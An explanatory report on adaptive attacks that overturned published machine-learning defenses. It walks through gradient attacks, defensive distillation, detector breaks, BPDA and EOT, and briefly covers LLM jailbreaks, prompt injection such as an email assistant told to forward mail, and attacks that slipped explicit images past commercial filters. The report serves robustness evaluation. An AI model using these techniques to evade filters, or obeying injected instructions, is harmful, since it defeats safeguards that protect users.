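# Adaptive attacks that overturned published machine-learning defenses

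## What a defense claims, and what an adaptive attacker does

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. This report covers attacks in which someone chooses a model's input to make the model fail. A defense may be a change to the model's training, a filter on its input, or a set of extra instructions. Researchers usually publish a defense with the success rate of the attacks they tested it against. For about a decade, other researchers have retested published defenses with their own attacks and measured very different rates. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a history of defenses that researchers tested against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke.

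Meta SecAlign is a language model with extra training against prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in the content a model reads. It let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that act through software tools. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, searched for attacks on Meta SecAlign itself, 96% succeeded. The 2% covered only the benchmark's fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can write new ones. Nasr and colleagues point to similar reversals for defenses against backdoors (triggers that an attacker plants during training), methods meant to make a model unlearn something, and privacy defenses.

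### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted the pixels in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step the image format can store. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, now labelled it a gibbon.

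For years it was fair to ask who would bother to use such attacks outside a laboratory, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives one answer. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered images with a standard attack on publicly available vision models, then showed the images to commercial systems whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get a system to mistake one person for another or to let explicit images past its filter. Their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

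A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a language model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe a simple one in which the user draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain word answers the drawn one. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, an email assistant might open a message that tells it to forward other mail to the attacker's address. The model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so it may follow the attacker's instruction.

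Text attacks of these kinds don't have to be small or hard to notice. The attacker can write almost anything in the space they control, which makes "robust" hard to define precisely. The term is much easier to define for images, which is where the basic vocabulary comes from.

### Attacking an image classifier, step by step

Write $x$ for an image, which to a computer is a list of numbers, $y$ for its true label, and $c(x)$ for the classifier's answer. The attacker looks for a second image $x'$ such that

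$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(x') \neq y.$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single number in the list. Researchers also use other distances, such as the straight-line distance between the two images, but this one is the easiest to picture. The budget $\epsilon$ is often 8/255, or about 0.031. An ordinary 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The change is faint, but the attacker can make it to all three colours of every pixel at once.

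Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes to an input can fool a model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who pushes every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, contains 3,072 numbers, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move the total by about $96m$. Random noise of the same size moves it far less because the pushes mostly cancel. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and their experiments support this.

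The attacker still has to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss is a single number that measures how badly those scores fit the true label. For each input number, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights until the loss is low, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels until the loss is high.

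Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in small repeated steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to a direction, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The panda attack was a single step of this kind. Repeating the step helps because the gradient changes as the image changes, so later steps can reverse a pixel's change if it was first moved in the wrong direction.

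Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The obvious next question is "under which attack?", and the answer makes a large difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks, a method known as adversarial training, and then attacked it in several ways with a budget of 8 steps out of 255:

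| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD images made to fool a different, ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted $x'$ fools the network. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable, so researchers use the best attack they have. An attack that succeeds on an image proves that the network can be fooled there, but one that fails may simply be too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and the 86.0% in the table is a valid but nearly useless bound. For the same reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running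 many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack did best on it.

Work on language models more often reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. A measured ASR is a lower bound, since a better attacker can only raise it. The rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or test cases. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts.

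### What the attacker may know and do

PGD uses the model's gradients, so it requires white-box access, meaning full access to the weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores or only its final text.

Black-box attackers can still estimate a gradient by querying the model repeatedly. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it carries over to the target, as Zhang and colleagues did.

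A defense that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. But a white-box test can overstate robustness. Some models show gradient masking, which means their gradients give attacks no useful direction even though adversarial examples still exist. PGD then fails and the measured robust accuracy is high, but an attack that doesn't use gradients may do better.

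Access is one part of the threat model, which states the limits on the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and queries. Athalye and colleagues' example of a complete, testable claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each value by at most 0.031. An attack must also stay within the stated limits to refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defense claims robustness only to changes below a certain straight-line distance, an attack that measures its changes another way may be useful research but doesn't break the defense.

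Some claims can be shown to be false without running an attack. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker with a budget of 0.7 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey rectangle. No classifier can then tell the images apart, so the 70% must have come from a weak attack.

The standard assumption in security engineering is Kerckhoffs's principle, stated by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of the design. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow a defender small secrets, provided that the defender can easily replace them if they leak and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Fresh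 random numbers at each query qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Similarly, Athalye and colleagues do not count a defense as more robust just because breaking it takes ten seconds of computation instead of one. Nasr and colleagues extend this reasoning to attacks that need a day on a cluster of graphics processors, which is still far less computation than breaking a cryptographic system is meant to require.

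This standard is arguably too strict for deciding whether to deploy a filter, because many real attackers know little and try little. Vassilev and colleagues themselves call black-box attacks the most practical kind, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters they broke can still stop unsophisticated attackers. The standard is much easier to defend for judging whether a published claim of robustness is true, because publication has described the design to everyone and most papers claim more than robustness against people who haven't read about it.

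### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that existed before the defense, or that an evaluator reuses against it without change. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense has been completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of how it works and stays within the threat model. Often the attacker only has to read the design, work out why the usual attack fails, and change the part that fails. If the gradient is useless, for instance, the attacker might pick a different loss function or estimate a direction from queries.

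Static tests tend to overstate a new defense's strength because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, researchers have tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, against existing defenses. These attacks may well perform badly on an unfamiliar defense even if it is weak. Strong off-the-shelf attacks have the same problem, so a test is adaptive only if the evaluator fits the attack to the defense. In research on language models, the static test is often a fixed list of jailbreak or injection prompts that worked on an earlier model. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive evaluation in this field to be in a worse state than it was for adversarial examples a decade ago.

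Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. Developers hold that data back during training and use it once, on the finished model, because a model adjusted to fit its test will score too well. Similarly, if designers see an attack succeed and patch the defense, that attack is now static, and its failure against the patched version is weak evidence that the defense works. They need a new attack designed for the patched version.

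The comparison is a good guide to procedure, but it makes the attack test look somewhat more reliable than it is. Held-out data are a sample of the inputs the model will receive, so the score on them estimates the score on the rest, with an error that can be calculated. The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, and it has no standard error because the attack isn't a sample.

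Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works to refute a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing more inputs at random hardly helps the defender. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, and an attacker doesn't search at random. An experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. How strongly that failure supports the defense depends on who attacked it, how hard they tried, and what they knew about its design. The exception is a certified defense, which comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output.

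## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2016–2017

Defensive distillation was one of the first defenses against adversarial examples reported to have a very large effect. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45% while lowering accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Within a year, a slightly modified version of the same attack succeeded against the defense 96.4% of the time.

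### How defensive distillation works

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}.$$

$Z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is a constant called the temperature, which is normally 1. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Papernot and colleagues found that the highest probability averaged 0.72 at a temperature of 1 and 0.11 at a temperature of 40.

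Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a small one on its probabilities. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for security:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
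3. Train a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities should make the second network less likely to become overconfident about ambiguous images. Papernot and colleagues also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said this step needed further formal analysis.

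They tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which several of them had developed earlier. JSMA uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes each by a large amount. In these tests, the attack could change at most 112 values per image. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to push each one into all nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

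| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation also shrank the gradients. At a temperature of 100, their average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model. They warned that other attacks might still work, but wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defense could adapt to it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the single-step gradient attack from the panda demonstration.

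### Why the attacks failed

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gave a much less encouraging explanation. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. At test time the logits are still large but are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

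A simplified case with only two classes shows what this does to an attack. Let $g$ be the gap between the logit of the true class $y$ and the logit of the wrong class $k$. The wrong class then has probability $p_k = 1/(1+e^{g})$, and the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x L = p_k\,\big(\nabla_x Z_k - \nabla_x Z_y\big).$$

With a gap of 10, $p_k$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. That is small, but 32-bit arithmetic can represent it, and PGD needs only the gradient's sign. With a gap of 1,000, $p_k$ is about $10^{-434}$. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD has no direction to move in. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic wouldn't help, because the smallest positive number in that format is about $5 \times 10^{-324}$.

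A gap of 1,000 is larger than the average in Carlini and Wagner's distilled network, where all ten logits summed to 482. But a gap above about 104 is enough to make the smaller logit's softmax probability round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Papernot and colleagues had computed their gradients in 32 bits, so the values below $10^{-40}$ were close to the smallest the format can represent.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so every label stays the same. The probabilities then barely change near the original image, which makes the gradients tiny, but an image with a different label may be just as close as before. A distilled network isn't an exact scaled copy of an ordinary one, but its tiny gradients were poor evidence of robustness for the same reason.

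JSMA failed against distilled networks because Papernot and colleagues used gradients of the softmax output. The original version of JSMA used the logits instead, but it also failed, because it gives every logit change equal weight. It may skip a pixel that helps the target class if changing that pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class by more, even though that class's probability would stay near zero. Larger logits make this flaw worse.

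Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by $T$ again before the softmax when computing gradients. With this and two other small changes, the attack on the distilled network reached its target class on 96.4% of the MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although they note the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

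### An attack on the logits

A month later Carlini and Wagner published a more general attack that doesn't use the softmax at all. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the squared straight-line distance from the original image. In the second, $t$ is the class the attacker wants, and the difference is how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score for $t$. When the two scores are equal, $f$ reaches zero. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the attack continue until the target class's score is higher by that margin. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attack runs repeatedly to find a suitable value for it.

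The gradient of $f$ is the difference between the gradients of two logits. It doesn't include the factor $p_k$ that rounded to zero, so it points in a useful direction however large the gap between the logits is.

Using the logits also helps on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a probability-based loss was typically about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and about $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. If $c$ is large enough to start the search, the loss later outweighs the distance term, and the attack makes an unnecessarily large change. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of $c$ works throughout.

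The attack found an adversarial example for every image on the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and so did two variants that measure distance differently. This success rate is less informative than the distances, because the attack had no limit on how much it could change an image. For a randomly chosen target class, distillation raised the average distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this slightly worse performance, which seems too dismissive of a near doubling on CIFAR-10. Still, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 color values changes each by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

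They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA's success fell as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but for the new attack the correlation between temperature and distance was only −0.05.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with $\kappa$ high enough that it misclassified them confidently, and then tested them on the distilled network. At $\kappa = 40$, essentially all of them were misclassified there too. Between two ordinary networks, $\kappa = 20$ was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

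Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the single-step gradient attack work, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. The original measurements against JSMA were reproducible, but the broader claim that distilled networks are robust was wrong. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a modified version, accepts that attackers can evade the original and discusses gradient masking, a problem also found in many later defenses.

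### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Classifying adversarial images correctly was proving very hard, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues still describe the robustness of vision systems as largely unsolved. Around 2016 several groups tried instead to detect adversarial images and refuse to classify them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers.

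Three of the detectors use a second neural network that learns to separate adversarial images from natural ones. Three more use principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most, to find or remove unusual patterns. Two apply other statistical tests. Of the last two, one blurs the image and the other adds randomness to the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector is present and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both models at once. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

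Six of the ten detectors performed significantly worse than their designers believed, even against zero-knowledge attackers, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of weak attacks. Against the logit attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. They found this detector very hard to train, so some of the drop may come from their reimplementation. They rebuilt seven of the ten defenses because the designers had not released their code.

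A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on MNIST against zero-knowledge attackers because the pixels around the border of an MNIST digit are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the border. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector could not distinguish natural from adversarial images on that dataset.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

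The perfect-knowledge attack needs one objective that covers both models. Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F$, and the detector has a single output $Z_D$ that is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner combine them into an imaginary classifier $G$ with an extra class for "adversarial". $G$ keeps the first $N$ logits and adds

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

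For example, if the largest ordinary logit is 8 and $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra logit is 12 and $G$ outputs "adversarial". If $Z_D$ is −0.5 instead, the extra logit is 4 and $G$ outputs the classifier's own label. An attack that makes $G$ output a chosen ordinary class therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector, so the attacker can run the logit attack on $G$ as on any other network.

The detector by Gong, Wang and Ku is a separate network trained on natural images and adversarial copies of them. On MNIST, it correctly identified 98% of the images in the zero-knowledge test. The attack on $G$ still succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it. The attack also worked with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, built the attack on one model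 and tested it on the other. Against a closely related detector by Grosse and colleagues, the attack succeeded 98% of the time at a distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for undefended models. Carlini and Wagner report identical results for Gong's detector.

Feinman and colleagues' detector held up best. It uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to run each image through 30 random versions of the classifier, and it flags the image if their predictions vary too much. In the zero-knowledge test, it caught 75% of the attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

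Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the same kind of combined function, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported a partly successful defense against an adaptive attack. But the variation score uses softmax probabilities, which brought back the scaling problem that had weakened earlier attacks. They therefore dropped the combined function, fixed $K$ random versions of the network, and added up the logit loss for all of them:

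$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If every version in the sample gives the target label, other random versions will probably give it too, so the detector measures little variation in their predictions. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST it raised the average distance from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people start to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten defenses they did not completely break.

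A few of the other nine detectors made attacks on MNIST noticeably harder. The most effective was a statistical test that compares an image's inner-layer values with those of training images in the same class. It failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their class than the originals did. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from natural ones. This conclusion covers only known properties, and the ten failures don't rule out a better detector.

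### Combining weak defenses

Combining weak detectors may help less than expected, because an attacker who knows about all of them can search for an image that they all miss. Three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would jointly miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but this search targets the mistakes they share.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defenses against adaptive attacks. Two were existing defenses whose parts were supposed to complement each other, and the third joined three detectors that different groups had designed separately. Attacks written for each combination defeated all of them with small changes to the images. Fooling the three detectors together took only slightly more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. Adversarial examples built against one defense also often worked against others,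 so the detectors' mistakes were far from independent.

Feature squeezing, one of the two existing defenses, makes one copy of the image with fewer colour levels and another with smoothed pixels. It flags the image if the classifier's probabilities differ too much between versions. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against static attacks, which don't take the defense into account. Warren He and colleagues looked for images that the classifier gets wrong in the same way in every version, so that there is no disagreement to detect. They found that the combined defense was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

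Colour reduction had some effect. On MNIST, reducing images to pure black and white raised the average distance from 1.38 to 3.86. He et al. describe such distortions as still very small, but Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice changes on MNIST at 3.81. With 3-bit colour on CIFAR-10, the distance rose from 0.214 to 0.945, and the changes remained imperceptible. Smoothing with the designers' preferred settings did not increase the distance on either dataset.

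### Why a very good detector would be surprising

These experiments broke particular detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about new ones. Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, use it to build a classifier that withstands input changes half as large.

A detector is robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. If an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat{x}$, the new classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label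 for that input.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original $x$, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but $x'$ and $x$ are both within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so they are within $\epsilon$ of each other. The detector gives no wrong labels within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the classifier's answer is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

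Tramèr proved that a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best published figure for such a classifier at the time, without extra training data, was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way and found that 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. None of those papers claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks completely broke many of the detectors.

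The main limitation is that the new classifier must search every input around $\hat{x}$, which is intractable for a deep network, so the construction is not a practical way to build a classifier. Good detectors may therefore exist even if the classifiers they imply are too slow to run. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the evidence suggests the limit is a shortage of training data. His construction needs no more data than the detector did, so he argues that the implied classifier should be as surprising as a fast one.

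This is a good reason to test a remarkable detector especially hard, but it doesn't prove that the detector fails. The proof also depends on a limit to how much the attacker can change the input, so it has little bearing on detectors later built for language models, where an attacker can rewrite the whole text.

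## Nine defenses at ICLR 2018 and the problem of obfuscated gradients

By 2018, it was standard practice to test new defenses against PGD or Carlini and Wagner's logit attack, and several appeared to withstand both. That year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 13 papers on defenses. In nine of them, the designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues re-tested these nine and broke six completely and one partially.

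All seven failures involved obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Researchers had known about gradient masking since defensive distillation. The slides for the study's conference talk include a reply to the objection that obfuscated gradients are just the same problem again, which is that seven of nine accepted defenses would not then have relied on them. That is a good reason to think designers had underestimated the problem, but not that it was new.

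Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under its designers' stated threat model, using data on which the designers had claimed robustness: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, they counted an attack as successful only if the network output a randomly chosen wrong class. They set this harder task because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

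Only four of the nine teams had published complete code, and Athalye's group wrote its own version of each defense. The group reproduced the original results against the designers' weaker attacks before trying stronger ones, and shared its findings with the designers. Most of the designers' papers had devoted about half their space to testing. The group's study won a best paper award at ICML, another large conference.

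### Three ways to lose a gradient

In the forward pass, a network computes its answer layer by layer. To get the gradient, the computer then works backward through the same layers and multiplies their rates of change. One bad layer can spoil the whole product, and Athalye and colleagues describe three ways this happens.

Shattered gradients come from numerical errors or from a step that has no useful rate of change, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the defense makes a different draw when it classifies the image. Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from defenses that run a network many times in a loop before classifying. Halving the gradient in each of 100 repetitions shrinks it to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size, and doubling it each time makes it about $10^{30}$ times larger.

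For shattered gradients, they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defenses put a preprocessor $g$, such as JPEG compression, in front of an ordinary classifier $f$. The preprocessor has to leave the picture nearly unchanged, or the classifier would stop recognizing it. Since $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that $g$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

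The attacker runs the current image $\hat{x}$ through the real preprocessor $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to adjust $\hat{x}$. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. If $g$ doesn't resemble the identity, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that does resemble $g$.

The attack has to run the defended classifier unchanged in the forward pass and use the smooth substitute only in the backward pass. Using the substitute in both passes made the attack completely ineffective against one defense and many times weaker against another. With the unchanged forward pass, each gradient is at least based on the classifier's actual output for that input.

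### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed a simple change to how a network receives its input. The aim was to break up the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, and Goodfellow was himself one of the designers. Instead of passing a pixel value $x$ to the network as one number, the defense turns it into a row of $l$ zeros and ones:

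$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l.$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not above 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. If the value rises slightly, to 0.67, the code stays the same. It changes only at the thresholds, where it jumps. The gradient with respect to the pixel is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}\cdot\frac{d\tau_k}{dx},$$

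and every $d\tau_k/dx$ is zero except at a threshold, where it doesn't exist. PGD therefore has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples can still exist, because an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can push a value of 0.69 past 0.7 and switch on a seventh position.

Because ordinary PGD could not run on these codes, Buckman and colleagues wrote an attack called LS-PGA that could. Under this attack, a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they also trained it on images LS-PGA had generated.

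Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA with this smooth replacement:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

For 0.66, the ten values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each one up recovers the code 1111110000. (The published formula rounds down, which must be a misprint, since that would give ten zeros.) The replacement has a slope of 1 in the six positions where the code is 1 and a slope of 0 in the other four, so the attacker's estimate of the gradient is the sum of the first six $\partial L/\partial \tau_k$. The forward pass still uses the real code.

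This attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 0% for the network without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. Athalye's group attribute this to training on images from LS-PGA, a weak attack, which did little to protect the network against a stronger one.

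The original paper contained a clue that its white-box attack was weak. That attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images that Buckman's group built on a different network, without access to the defended model, lowered it to 67%.

### Random resizing and an "impossible" attack

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness instead. Their defense resizes a 299×299-pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels on a side, then places it at a random position on a black 331×331 background. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and the defense picks one at random each time it classifies an image. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than three percentage points.

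Xie and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the randomization and attackers who didn't. The best-informed attacker looked for a single change that worked on 21 fixed patterns at once, built from five sizes and up to five positions for each size. In this test, Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, kept 62.9% accuracy against the logit attack and 32.8% against a single gradient step with a budget of 10/255. They recognized that an attack on all the patterns would be stronger, but called it "computationally impossible" because it would have to defeat so many patterns at once and might never converge.

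The attacker doesn't need to try them all. Athalye and others had already developed a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average result over the random transformations $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of $k$ random draws gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

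The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of draws and how much the gradients differ between patterns, but hardly on how many patterns exist. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a city. The attacker also makes new draws at every step. Athalye and colleagues think the attack on 21 fixed patterns did poorly because its changes worked only on those patterns.

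An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0% at a budget of 0.031, which is smaller than 10/255. The attack made the network output the attacker's chosen class every time. An image counted as a success only if it fooled the defense on all ten random draws. An image that fooled it on 90% of draws would pass that test only about a third of the time.

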